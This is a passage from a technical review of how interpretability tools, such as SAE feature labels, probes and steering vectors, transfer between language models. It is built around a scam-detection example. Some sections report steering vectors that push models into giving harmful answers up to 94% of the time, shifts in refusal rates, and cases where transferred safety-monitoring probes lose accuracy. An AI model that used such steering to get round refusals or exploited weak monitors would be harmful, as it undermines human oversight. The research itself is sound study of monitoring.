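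A concept that B represents outside these subspaces gets no label from this route. A proposal by Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* helps to explain this. They propose that the activations of related networks are different linear projections of one larger set of shared features. A map from A to B goes back from A's projection to the shared space, then forward to B's projection. If A's projection has discarded a feature, the map cannot restore it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rank limit partly explains why transferred SAEs perform worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. They also train the transferred SAE further on B, which can remove the limit. But this training can also change what a feature responds to, so the old labels need to be checked again.

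### When the geometry is right and the label is wrong

Even if the map is accurate, B may divide the scam concept differently from A. It could have separate features for phishing, fake invoices and advance-fee fraud. If these three directions are perpendicular and A's scam direction maps to their sum, the mapped direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them. The scam label is then too broad for any one feature, and matching it only to the closest feature leaves the other two unlabeled.

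A difference in dictionary size alone can cause splitting. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared different-sized dictionaries of a kind closely related to SAEs, and counted two features as a match if their output directions had a cosine above 0.5. On average across layers, 57.0% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. An engineer who compares A's SAE with a larger one for B should expect some splitting even if the two networks are very similar.

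B's features may also merge concepts that A's keep apart. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studies SAEs shared between images and text, and shows that when an SAE has fewer features than directions to represent, some distinct directions have to share a feature. If a feature in B lies halfway between perpendicular directions for scams and adverts, its cosine with each is 0.71. It could easily be the best match for A's scam feature, but "unwanted mail" would be a more accurate label than "scam".

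The label may describe what activates B's feature but not what B does with it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict from one language model's activations whether its answer was correct, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' answers. The small gain over guessing is weak evidence that the probes transferred well, but the study illustrates how a model can hold information that has little effect on its answers.

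A feature's role can also partly change. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After they transferred the feature to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one head but also switched on another. A label such as "switches off attention" would describe only part of the feature's role in the larger model.

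The choice of layer also matters. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that steering could change the output language in four model families, but the most effective layers differed widely between models. If the engineer maps A's scam feature to a layer of B with similar activations, a probe there may detect the concept well, but steering there may do little.

Successful stitching does not rule out these problems. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that could be stitched together even though they had learned to use different visual cues for the same task. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a map trained to make B's outputs match A's can use directions in A that have no effect on A's behaviour. A stitched spam filter could therefore classify emails correctly using information in A's activations that does not affect A's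 outputs, and an engineer who labelled B's features through that map would credit A with a concept it does not use.

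## How well have labels, probes and steering vectors transferred between networks?

In tests on real language models, transferred probes and steering vectors often work nearly as well as native ones, which are built from the target network's own activations. But they fail badly for some concepts and some models. Fewer studies have tested labels. Some of the best results relied on hundreds of thousands of anchors, while the engineer has 50.

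### One labelled network for many others

Atlas-Alignment, the method of Puri and colleagues, comes closest to what the engineer wants. Its labelled network is Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 20. They call this labelled space a "Concept Atlas". The target networks were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B, and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

They fitted the maps on 500,000 sentences from the Pile, a public text collection, and tested them on another 500,000. The networks split text into different tokens, so each sentence had one vector per network, containing the highest value each unit or feature reached at any token. They compared five ways of relating the target's units to the atlas's features: covariance, correlation, least-squares regression, a Procrustes map fitted after scaling every vector to length one, and a simplified form of Semantic Lens. This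 last method describes each unit by the average atlas activations on the sentences that activate it most.

To test whether translated features still pick out the right sentences, they translated each of 100 random atlas features into a direction in the target and ranked the test sentences by their similarity to that direction. Average precision measures how close to the top this ranking puts the sentences that activate the original feature. Each of those sentences gets a score, which is the share of sentences ranked at or above it that activate the feature, and average precision is the mean of these scores. If only two sentences activate the feature and they rank first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

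In a separate retrieval test, Puri and colleagues looked for single units in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama. Each unit already had its own label, and a language model wrote 20 sentences from that label. The researchers averaged the atlas's activations on those sentences, translated the average into Llama's space, and checked how high the unit ranked. The table also includes a steering test, described below.

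| Method | Average precision | Retrieval (mean reciprocal rank) | Steering score, five layers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or random direction | 0.046 | 0.015 | 1.6 |
| Covariance | 0.16–0.24 | 0.16 | 36.1 |
| Correlation | 0.16–0.24 | 0.25 | 48.0 |
| Least squares | 0.13–0.23 | 0.03 | 7.2 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.11–0.19 | 0.80 | 23.1 |
| Procrustes | 0.36–0.49 | 0.97 | 85.1 |

The Procrustes map is clearly the best. It finds the right unit almost every time, but its average precision stays below one half.

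### Why retrieval looks so much better

Retrieval is an easier task. The search apparently covered only the 454 units that had passed a quality filter, out of 14,336 in the layer, because the chance level of 0.015 matches a random ranking of 454 candidates. The filter kept units with reliable labels and dropped any unit that was not the most active one on its own 20 sentences. The remaining units are distinct enough that even a rough direction can separate them.

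Each query also averages 20 sentences, which removes much of the noise. Suppose a translated direction scores scam emails 1.5 standard deviations higher than other emails on average. A random scam then outscores a random other email 86% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC, and 0.86 was also the Procrustes map's best AUROC in the sentence-ranking test. If the noise is independent, averaging 20 scams shrinks it by a factor of √20, so the same gap becomes 1.5 × √20, or about 6.7, standard deviations and is easy to detect.

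Single emails are much harder to sort. Suppose 4.6% of emails are scams, the share implied by the chance level of 0.046 for an average atlas feature. If the engineer flags every email that scores at least two standard deviations above the average for ordinary emails, this catches 31% of the scams, and about six in ten flagged emails are not scams. The translated direction would make a poor scam filter, but it could still show the engineer where in B to look for the concept.

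The retrieval test also uses only the atlas's activations, not its labels. It is therefore strong evidence that the map matches directions, but it doesn't check whether an atlas feature's label is true of the unit it matches.

### How the results depend on the number of sentences

Puri and colleagues refitted the maps for layer 19 on smaller samples.

| Sentences | Procrustes: average precision | Procrustes: retrieval | Least squares: average precision | Least squares: retrieval |
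|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 500,000 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Atlas-Alignment achieves nearly its full result with a tenth of the data, but not with a thousand sentences. At that size, plain covariance had a slightly higher average precision than the Procrustes map (0.22 against 0.21). Atlas-Alignment therefore needs many anchors, and 50 emails would be far too few.

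The decline of least squares is odd, because 500,000 sentences is about 30 per atlas feature, which should be plenty. One possible reason is that many atlas features are active on only a few sentences, so an unpenalised regression gives them large and unreliable weights. Ridge regression might prevent this, but it was not among the five methods.

### Steering with labels alone

The steering test does use the labels. Puri and colleagues chose ten topics and picked the atlas features whose labels fitted each one, from 4 features for "dogs and cats" to 34 for "driving and cars". They translated each group into a steering vector, added it to the target's activations at different strengths while the target continued 32 short prompts, and had a language model judge whether each continuation expressed the topic. If a share r₀ expressed it without steering and r with it, the score is

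100 × (r − r₀)/(1 − r₀)

at the best strength. The Procrustes map scored 24 on GPT-2, 25 on the largest Qwen model, 27 to 55 on single layers of Llama, and 85 when it steered five layers of Llama at once.

This is the best evidence in the study that labels transfer, because a label chosen in Gemma led to text on the same topic in Llama. But the score does not measure whether the text still makes sense. In one sample, Llama was supposed to tell a joke while steered towards "Reddit comments", but kept repeating that it did not understand the joke.

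Puri and colleagues also computed steering vectors directly in Llama, using 136 to 171 example sentences per topic. These averaged 37.8 over the five layers, while vectors computed from the same sentences in the atlas and then translated averaged 32.2. In the main experiment, queries made from labels alone averaged 41.6 on those layers. If the two experiments are comparable, choosing features by their labels worked about as well as computing vectors from examples in Llama.

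### Transfer within a model family

Chen and colleagues studied an easier case, in which a smaller and a larger model come from the same family and split text into the same tokens, so every token can serve as an anchor. They fitted affine maps on 180,000 web texts, which gave up to 92 million pairs, or 23 million for the Gemma models.

They tested the maps by stitching the first part of one model to the last part of the other. The table shows next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

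| Family | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched model that starts with the small model's layers and finishes with the large model's does as well as the small model alone with GPT-2, but worse than either model with Gemma. Its loss there is 3.28, against 2.36 for the large model, so it typically gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the large model does. Mapping the small model's activations into the large model and back reduced performance by less than 1%, so the map loses little of the small model's information. The large model's later layers apparently rely on information that the small model never computed.

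This gap also affects SAEs. When Chen and colleagues used the maps to transfer a whole SAE to the larger model, it left 39 to 52% of the variation in that model's activations unexplained, compared with 11 to 21% for the original SAE in the smaller model. An engineer who did no further work would have a label for every transferred feature, but those features would not account for a large part of B's activations.

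The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% explained variation with 30 to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the computation for the map, which was about 1% of a full training run. This saving applies only if the small model's SAE already exists, and for small SAEs the map can take more computation than it saves. The features also moved less from their starting directions than they did after a random start, which suggests that many old labels might still apply after the extra training.

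### Which features and concepts transferred

Chen and colleagues also asked what kind of feature transfers best. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but change the meaning, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic otherwise. They then correlated each feature's contribution to predicting the next token before transfer with its contribution after transfer.

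Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features transferred either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues point out that structural features tend to be active more often, so a map that minimises average error is more likely to preserve them. The scam feature is semantic and rarely active, so its transfer is harder to predict.

Chen and colleagues also found that some probes transferred better than others. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model's full activations was about as accurate on the larger model, without retraining, as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE features beat random features on most tasks, but did poorly on programming code and on identifying languages until they were retrained.

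To test steering, they tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. They computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of translated sentences and measured how often the model answered in the intended language. The table gives these rates as percentages for some of the 20 languages, along with the average over all 20.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, vector from 2B |
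|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

German transfers almost perfectly in both directions, while Latvian does not transfer at all. For French on the 9B model, the transferred vector works although the native one nearly fails, so a native vector's performance is not always an upper limit. A weak native result can make transfer look better than it is, so the 2B columns are the fairer comparison.

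Languages that are common in the web texts used to fit the map tended to transfer better, as one would expect if the map had too few anchors for rare languages. Even a set of 23 million pairs can contain very little Latvian. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the models computed them on chat formatting tokens, which never appear in ordinary web text.

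### Steering vectors between families

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a least-squares map to transfer steering vectors for 11 concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the transferred harmfulness vectors, the target models gave harmful answers 94% of the time on average, compared with 95% with their own vectors and almost never without steering.

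This result is less impressive than it looks, because they fitted the map on the same examples that defined the concept. Suppose the steering vector in A is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. If a linear map M sends A's activation for each of these examples exactly to B's, then

M(mean⁺_A − mean⁻_A) = mean⁺_B − mean⁻_B

The right-hand side is B's native steering vector. Anyone who can fit this map already has B's activations on the examples and could compute the native vector directly.

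Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, fitting the map on examples of a different concept. The average rate of harmful answers then fell from 94% to 51%. The rate was still 94% for transfer from Qwen2 to Llama 2, but between 32% and 64% for the other five pairs. Over all concepts and measures, they report only 17 failures in 216 cases, but they count any improvement over no steering, however small, as a success.

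They also report that a harmfulness vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model made the 7-billion-parameter version give harmful answers more than 85% of the time. The small model's own rate never exceeded 54%. The map again came from the concept's own examples, so the larger model's activations may have supplied much of the direction.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map without running any text through the models. A language model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and these vectors can serve as anchors for tokens that both vocabularies contain. The map uses 100,000 randomly sampled tokens, according to a description of the method in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025). When steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models were mapped to the 8-billion-parameter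 model, they mostly had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. The method seems best suited to related models, since unrelated ones may share far fewer tokens.

Bello and colleagues likewise steer larger models with vectors from smaller ones, but their formula also adds the affine map's shift, which should cancel for a steering vector. Keeping the shift adds the same offset to every concept's vector, whatever the concept, and this could help or hurt steering by chance.

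Adding any large vector to a model's activations can change what it writes, so a steering test needs controls. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies a strict test to directions mapped between model families. It compares each vector with a random one, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source model, all of the same length. It counts an effect as specific to the direction only if every control produces less than half of that effect.

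### Probes with a few hundred anchors

A few hundred anchors may be enough to monitor B, which requires only a score for each email. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) built relative representations from all layers of a model, using the angles between each input and 300 or 600 anchors. They trained a probe on these angles in one model and applied it unchanged to another. This requires only running the anchors through the new model, without any labels.

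The table shows the AUROC for some of their tasks. "Standard" is an ordinary probe on the target's own activations, and "anchored" is a probe on the target's own angles. For the transferred probe, they used whichever source model's probe did best on the other source models.

| Task | Standard, native | Anchored, native | Anchored, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
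| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| Correct option, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

A small drop in AUROC can mean that a probe misses many more unsafe answers. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.949 catches 85% of unsafe answers at a false alarm rate of 10%, while one with 0.864 catches only 61%. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured performance at that false alarm rate.

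Such a small number of anchors may be enough because they came from the same dataset as the test inputs and so covered the relevant part of the latent space. When the dataset changed along with the model, the AUROC for unsafe answers was 0.651 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails. The Toxic-chat conversations were further from the BeaverTails anchors than the BeaverTails inputs were from the Toxic-chat anchors.

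Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes for correct maths solutions scored 0.524 (chance is 0.5) on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on that model scored 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probes failed to detect it. A probe for general knowledge transferred well from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, scoring 0.948 against 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model, but transfer in the other direction was near chance.

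Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 300 general prompts as anchors for ten behaviours, such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment. They held out one model at a time and trained probes on the others. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the held-out model came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi families, but 0.74 for Gemma. When a single probe classified prompts into the ten behaviours, accuracy was 83% for the other four families and 16% for Gemma.

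These probes may partly detect datasets instead of behaviours. For toxicity, the positive examples were online comments and the negative ones were news items, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing comments from news. The average AUROC was about 0.98 on the four tasks whose positive and negative examples came from different datasets, but 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for emotion, where both kinds came from one dataset. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well its directions agreed with those of the other families, which requires labelled examples from the target model too.

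They turned the anchor coordinates back into steering vectors by adding up the target's anchor vectors, each weighted by its coordinate. This is only a rough inverse, because even between two copies of one network it would stretch the vector towards the directions in which the anchors vary most. The vectors still worked on Mistral. Refusal rates on three sets of prompts were 22, 43 and 46 percentage points higher with a strong push towards refusal than with an equally strong push away from it, so the change from normal behaviour is smaller than these differences. Random vectors had almost no effect.

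### A case from vision

In image networks, a concept can also be transferred through example images, which people can look at. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, compared three object detectors with different architectures. They used one of these, YOLOv5, to find image patches showing heads, torsos and legs, pasted the patches onto random noise, and trained a separate concept vector for each body part in every network. They checked whether the vectors ranked 200 new photographs similarly. The networks had learned similar concepts, which appeared at a similar relative depth in each.

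This method transfers the concept through image patches and gives each network a vector in its own latent space, without a map between the networks. The engineer could do the same with text by collecting the emails that most activate A's scam feature and using them to train a probe in B.

Other vision researchers do use a map. Puri and colleagues describe methods, such as the text-to-concept work of Moayeri and colleagues (2023), that align a vision network with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. CLIP turns a typed phrase into a vector in that space, and the alignment can relate this vector to the vision network's features. Text-only models had no equivalent reference space, and the Concept Atlas is meant to provide one.

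### The studies side by side

The table uses averages where a study tested several models or layers. A dash means that there is no comparable native score.

| Study | What it transferred | Between | Pairs for the map | Result | Native tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | Queries for single units | Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 sentences | Mean reciprocal rank 0.97 | – |
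| Puri and colleagues | Steering vectors for topics | Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 sentences | Score 32 | Score 38 |
| Chen and colleagues | Steering vectors for languages | Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 23 million tokens | 29% of answers | 54% of answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Steering vectors for harmfulness | Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 | Examples of another concept | 51% of answers | 95% of answers |
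| *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* | Steering vectors | Llama 3 1B and 3B to 8B | 100,000 vocabulary tokens | Similar effects in most cases | – |
| Bakker and Louizos | Probes for unsafe answers | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models | 600 prompts | AUROC 0.84–0.86 | AUROC 0.89–0.97 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Probe for correct maths | Four-model pool to GPT-OSS-20B | 300 prompts | AUROC 0.52 | AUROC 0.79 |
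| Kim and Han | Probes for ten behaviours | Five families, tested on four | 300 prompts | AUROC 0.95 | – |

### Transfer or a fresh start?

If the engineer wants to detect or steer towards one known concept, a native tool is usually the better choice. Puri and colleagues built native steering vectors from fewer than 200 generated sentences per topic, and these beat the translated ones on average. A language model can write 200 scam emails and 200 honest adverts in minutes, and the engineer could use them to build a probe in B without using A.

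Transfer makes more sense when the engineer wants to search B for thousands of concepts. Atlas-Alignment uses 500,000 sentences, or about 15 million tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their Pythia SAEs on 4 billion tokens. Puri and colleagues estimate that interpreting a new model with their approach takes 10 to 100 times fewer resources. Transfer can also help when A's labelled examples are private or expensive. Bakker and Louizos suggest that one organisation could develop a probe on a model it can access, and another could run it on a private model without sharing data.

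The evidence for transfer is strongest when B is an updated version of A. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found alignment scores above 0.8 between successive training stages of one model, but only limited alignment between the concepts of Qwen and Llama models. If the company fine-tuned A to produce B, the engineer could start with A's SAE and labels and check where they no longer fit B.

Labels transferred from A also cannot describe features that A lacks. If B can plan a fraud over several emails and A cannot, an auditor has to study B directly to find the features involved.

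One way to interpret network B without a labelled SAE or a map from network A is to train a language model to describe B's activations in ordinary sentences. The model could describe what B represents while processing a particular email. But it must first learn to interpret B's activations, and a fluent description can be wrong in the same way as a label borrowed from A.

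## What goes wrong when the networks differ in training data, architecture or size?

A failed transfer, like that of the Latvian steering vector, can result from differences in the networks' training text, architecture or size. It can also result from the SAE the engineer uses to look for the feature, even when the networks' representations match.

### Different training data

A network learns where to place a concept from the contexts in which the concept appears. In the idealised contrastive learners that Huh and colleagues studied, the similarity of two items depends on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose "prince" appears in 1% of A's training texts, "bank transfer" in 2%, and both in 0.5%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.02% of texts, so the ratio is 25 and its natural logarithm, which sets the similarity, is 3.2. Now suppose a filter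 has removed the scams from B's training data, so that the phrases appear together in only 0.02% of texts, while each is still as common as in A. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the phrases are close in A but unrelated in B.

Co-occurrence counts are noisier for rare concepts. If two items occur together k times, the logarithm of that count varies by chance by about 1/√k, which is 0.05 for 400 occurrences and 0.5 for four. A rare concept can therefore have different neighbours in two networks even if their training texts are random samples from the same source.

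The best-studied case is word translation. Researchers train word vectors separately on text in two languages, then look for a rotation that maps each word's vector to that of its translation. Known translations serve as anchors, but a 2018 method by Conneau and colleagues worked without them. It trained a map until a second network could no longer distinguish mapped English vectors from Spanish ones, then used the most reliable translations it produced as anchors to fit a Procrustes map.

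Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried this method on harder language pairs. They also tried a simple alternative that uses identically spelled words as anchors. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the nearest vector was a correct translation.

| Languages | No anchors | Identical words as anchors |
|---|---|---|
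| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The near-zero scores mean that the search failed, not that the spaces have nothing in common. Crude anchors were enough to translate more than a quarter of the Finnish words. Even without anchors, about one run in ten on the three hardest pairs did as well as Turkish.

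The subject of the text mattered as much as the language. Søgaard and colleagues trained word vectors on 1.1 million sentences each from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. Without anchors, English and Spanish vectors matched well when both came from the same source, but almost never when the sources differed. Using identical words as anchors gave decent results for many of the mixed-source pairs.

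Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, asked how much of the mismatch between word vector spaces comes from the amount of training rather than the languages. In one experiment they aligned English with English, using the same algorithm on both sides but less text on one, so every word should have matched itself. Frequent words did so only when the smaller corpus had a million sentences, and rarer words only when it had five million. So two networks can represent rare concepts differently because one has not had enough training.

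Vulić and colleagues also compared Spanish with Basque, which is much harder to align with English. With full Wikipedias, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.757 for Spanish and 0.466 for Basque, a gap of 0.291. When they gave both languages the same amount of text on the same topics and reduced words to their dictionary forms, the gap fell to 0.129. They conclude that training conditions explain much of the difference between languages. But the gap narrowed because Spanish fell to 0.533, while Basque fell only slightly, to 0.404. The experiment shows that poor training data can make an easy pair hard to align, but it doesn't show that good data would make a pair like English and Basque easy. Søgaard and colleagues had tried a corpus of 1.7 billion words for Finnish, and the anchor-free method still failed.

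Fine-tuning is a more selective change in training data. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. The features specific to the chat model responded to inputs such as harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of these features fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

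Ordinary emails and web pages contain no such markers, so even a million of them would give the engineer no anchors for these features. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of why vectors for formatting instructions transferred poorly. These features also affect what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues split the features that looked most chat-specific into two halves, added each half separately to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few words of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

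### Different architectures and training objectives

Two networks trained on the same text can still arrange it differently if they were trained on different tasks. For example, the skip-gram algorithm learns word vectors by predicting the surrounding words from a word, while CBOW predicts a word from those around it. When Søgaard and colleagues used skip-gram for both English and Spanish, anchor-free matching was right 81.9% of the time. When they switched only the Spanish side to CBOW, it was right 0.0% of the time, although the CBOW vectors captured similarity between Spanish words about as well as the skip-gram vectors did. Smaller changes, such as a wider context window, lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

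The evidence for language models is more encouraging. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Both models learned from the same text and used the same tokeniser. They trained an SAE on every layer of each model, ran both models on a million tokens, and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

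| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another random seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The average correlation for Mamba is 0.26 below a perfect 1. Of this gap, 0.19 appears even when both SAEs are trained on the same network, another 0.05 when the networks have different seeds, and only 0.02 more when the architecture also changes. The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so there were twice as many features to choose from.

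Simple features also matched better than complex ones, which the average does not show. The features that matched almost perfectly mostly responded to single tokens, such as a suffix or a digit. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair had the same theme, because the two fired most strongly on different examples. A's scam feature would probably be in this group, so a correlation of 0.5 would not rule out a genuine counterpart in B.

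The engineer also has to choose which layers to compare, and layers at the same relative depth are a sensible place to start. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that a feature at layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers most likely had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Mikriukov and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks.

Matching positions in the text is harder. Mamba often writes information about a token into its internal state only at the next token, so comparing that state with a transformer's activations token by token requires shifting one of them by a position. Different tokenisers cause a similar problem. A's tokeniser might split "defrauding" into "def", "raud" and "ing", and B's into "defraud" and "ing". If an engineer pairs third token with third token, A's "ing" goes with the start of B's next word, and many later pairs will be wrong too. The engineer should instead pair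 positions where both models have processed the same text. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) handled the different tokenisers of Llama and Qwen by expanding windows of text until they could pair the activations.

Vision models show the effect of the training objective more clearly, because researchers can keep the architecture fixed. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) compared four vision transformers of the same design. One learned to classify labelled photographs. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, DINO to give consistent outputs for different views of a picture, and MAE to fill in missing parts of a picture. For each layer, the researchers sorted image patches into clusters, treated the clusters as concepts, and measured how far two networks agreed on which pairs of patches belong together.

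The networks agreed more in their early layers than in their late ones. DINO and MAE, which use neither labels nor captions, were more like each other than like CLIP or the classifier. At layer 6, they shared concepts such as zebra stripes and blurriness, but some others, such as fountains and fog, had no close match. At layer 11, DINO, MAE and CLIP grouped different kinds of dog together, whereas the classifier's concepts were much less organised by meaning. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that pushing similar classes apart may help a classifier avoid confusing them. A broad label such as "dogs" would then fit one region of DINO's space but several scattered regions of the classifier's.

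Some of this disagreement comes from the clustering. Two runs on the same late layer typically had an agreement score of only about 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

Vielhaben and colleagues let their clusters take any shape, including curved surfaces, because a concept may not lie along a single direction. They checked their method by counting how often a layer's concepts were most similar to those of the layer next to it, as one would expect. For image patches, the method tied with ordinary round clusters on two of the four networks and was slightly better on the other two, which is modest evidence that the curved shapes matter.

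When a concept lies on a curve, matching single directions can fail even between identical spaces. Suppose A and B both place the months on the same circle, and each network's SAE covers it with three evenly spaced features. A's features may point towards January, May and September, and B's towards March, July and November. Each of A's features is then 60 degrees from the nearest feature in B, so their cosine is 0.5. An engineer who requires a cosine of 0.7 would conclude that B has no counterpart for any of A's features.

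### Two dictionaries for one network

This kind of mismatch is common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

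So even if B were an exact copy of A, more than half of A's labels might have no matching feature in a new SAE trained on B. Any comparison of two networks through separate SAEs includes this baseline mismatch, before differences between the networks add to it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. The table counts a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if in at most 5%. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active features, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

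| SAE type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible SAE also explains the least of the network's activity. With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK features levelled off at about 8%.

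Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a few stable features from the SAE's output damaged the model's predictions more than removing many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and were more likely to respond to fragments of words. This is reassuring for a concept such as fraud, but a fraud feature is also rarely active, and rare features are less likely to reappear.

A dictionary can lack a particular feature and still capture its information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds span similar subspaces, as the three-feature dictionaries for the months do. They reproduced the effect with artificial data that had 100 true features, 20 of them confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane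 equally well. The unstable features in GPT-2 occupy a much larger subspace, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, so knowing the subspace narrows the search only a little.

A feature's label doesn't show whether the feature has a close match in the other SAE. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" predicted one feature's activity well, but that feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

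### Different sizes

A larger network can represent finer distinctions. If B has separate directions for phishing, fake invoices and advance-fee fraud, as in the earlier example, A's scam label is too broad for each of them. When labels transfer from B to A, all three directions map to A's scam direction, and whichever label the engineer keeps is too narrow.

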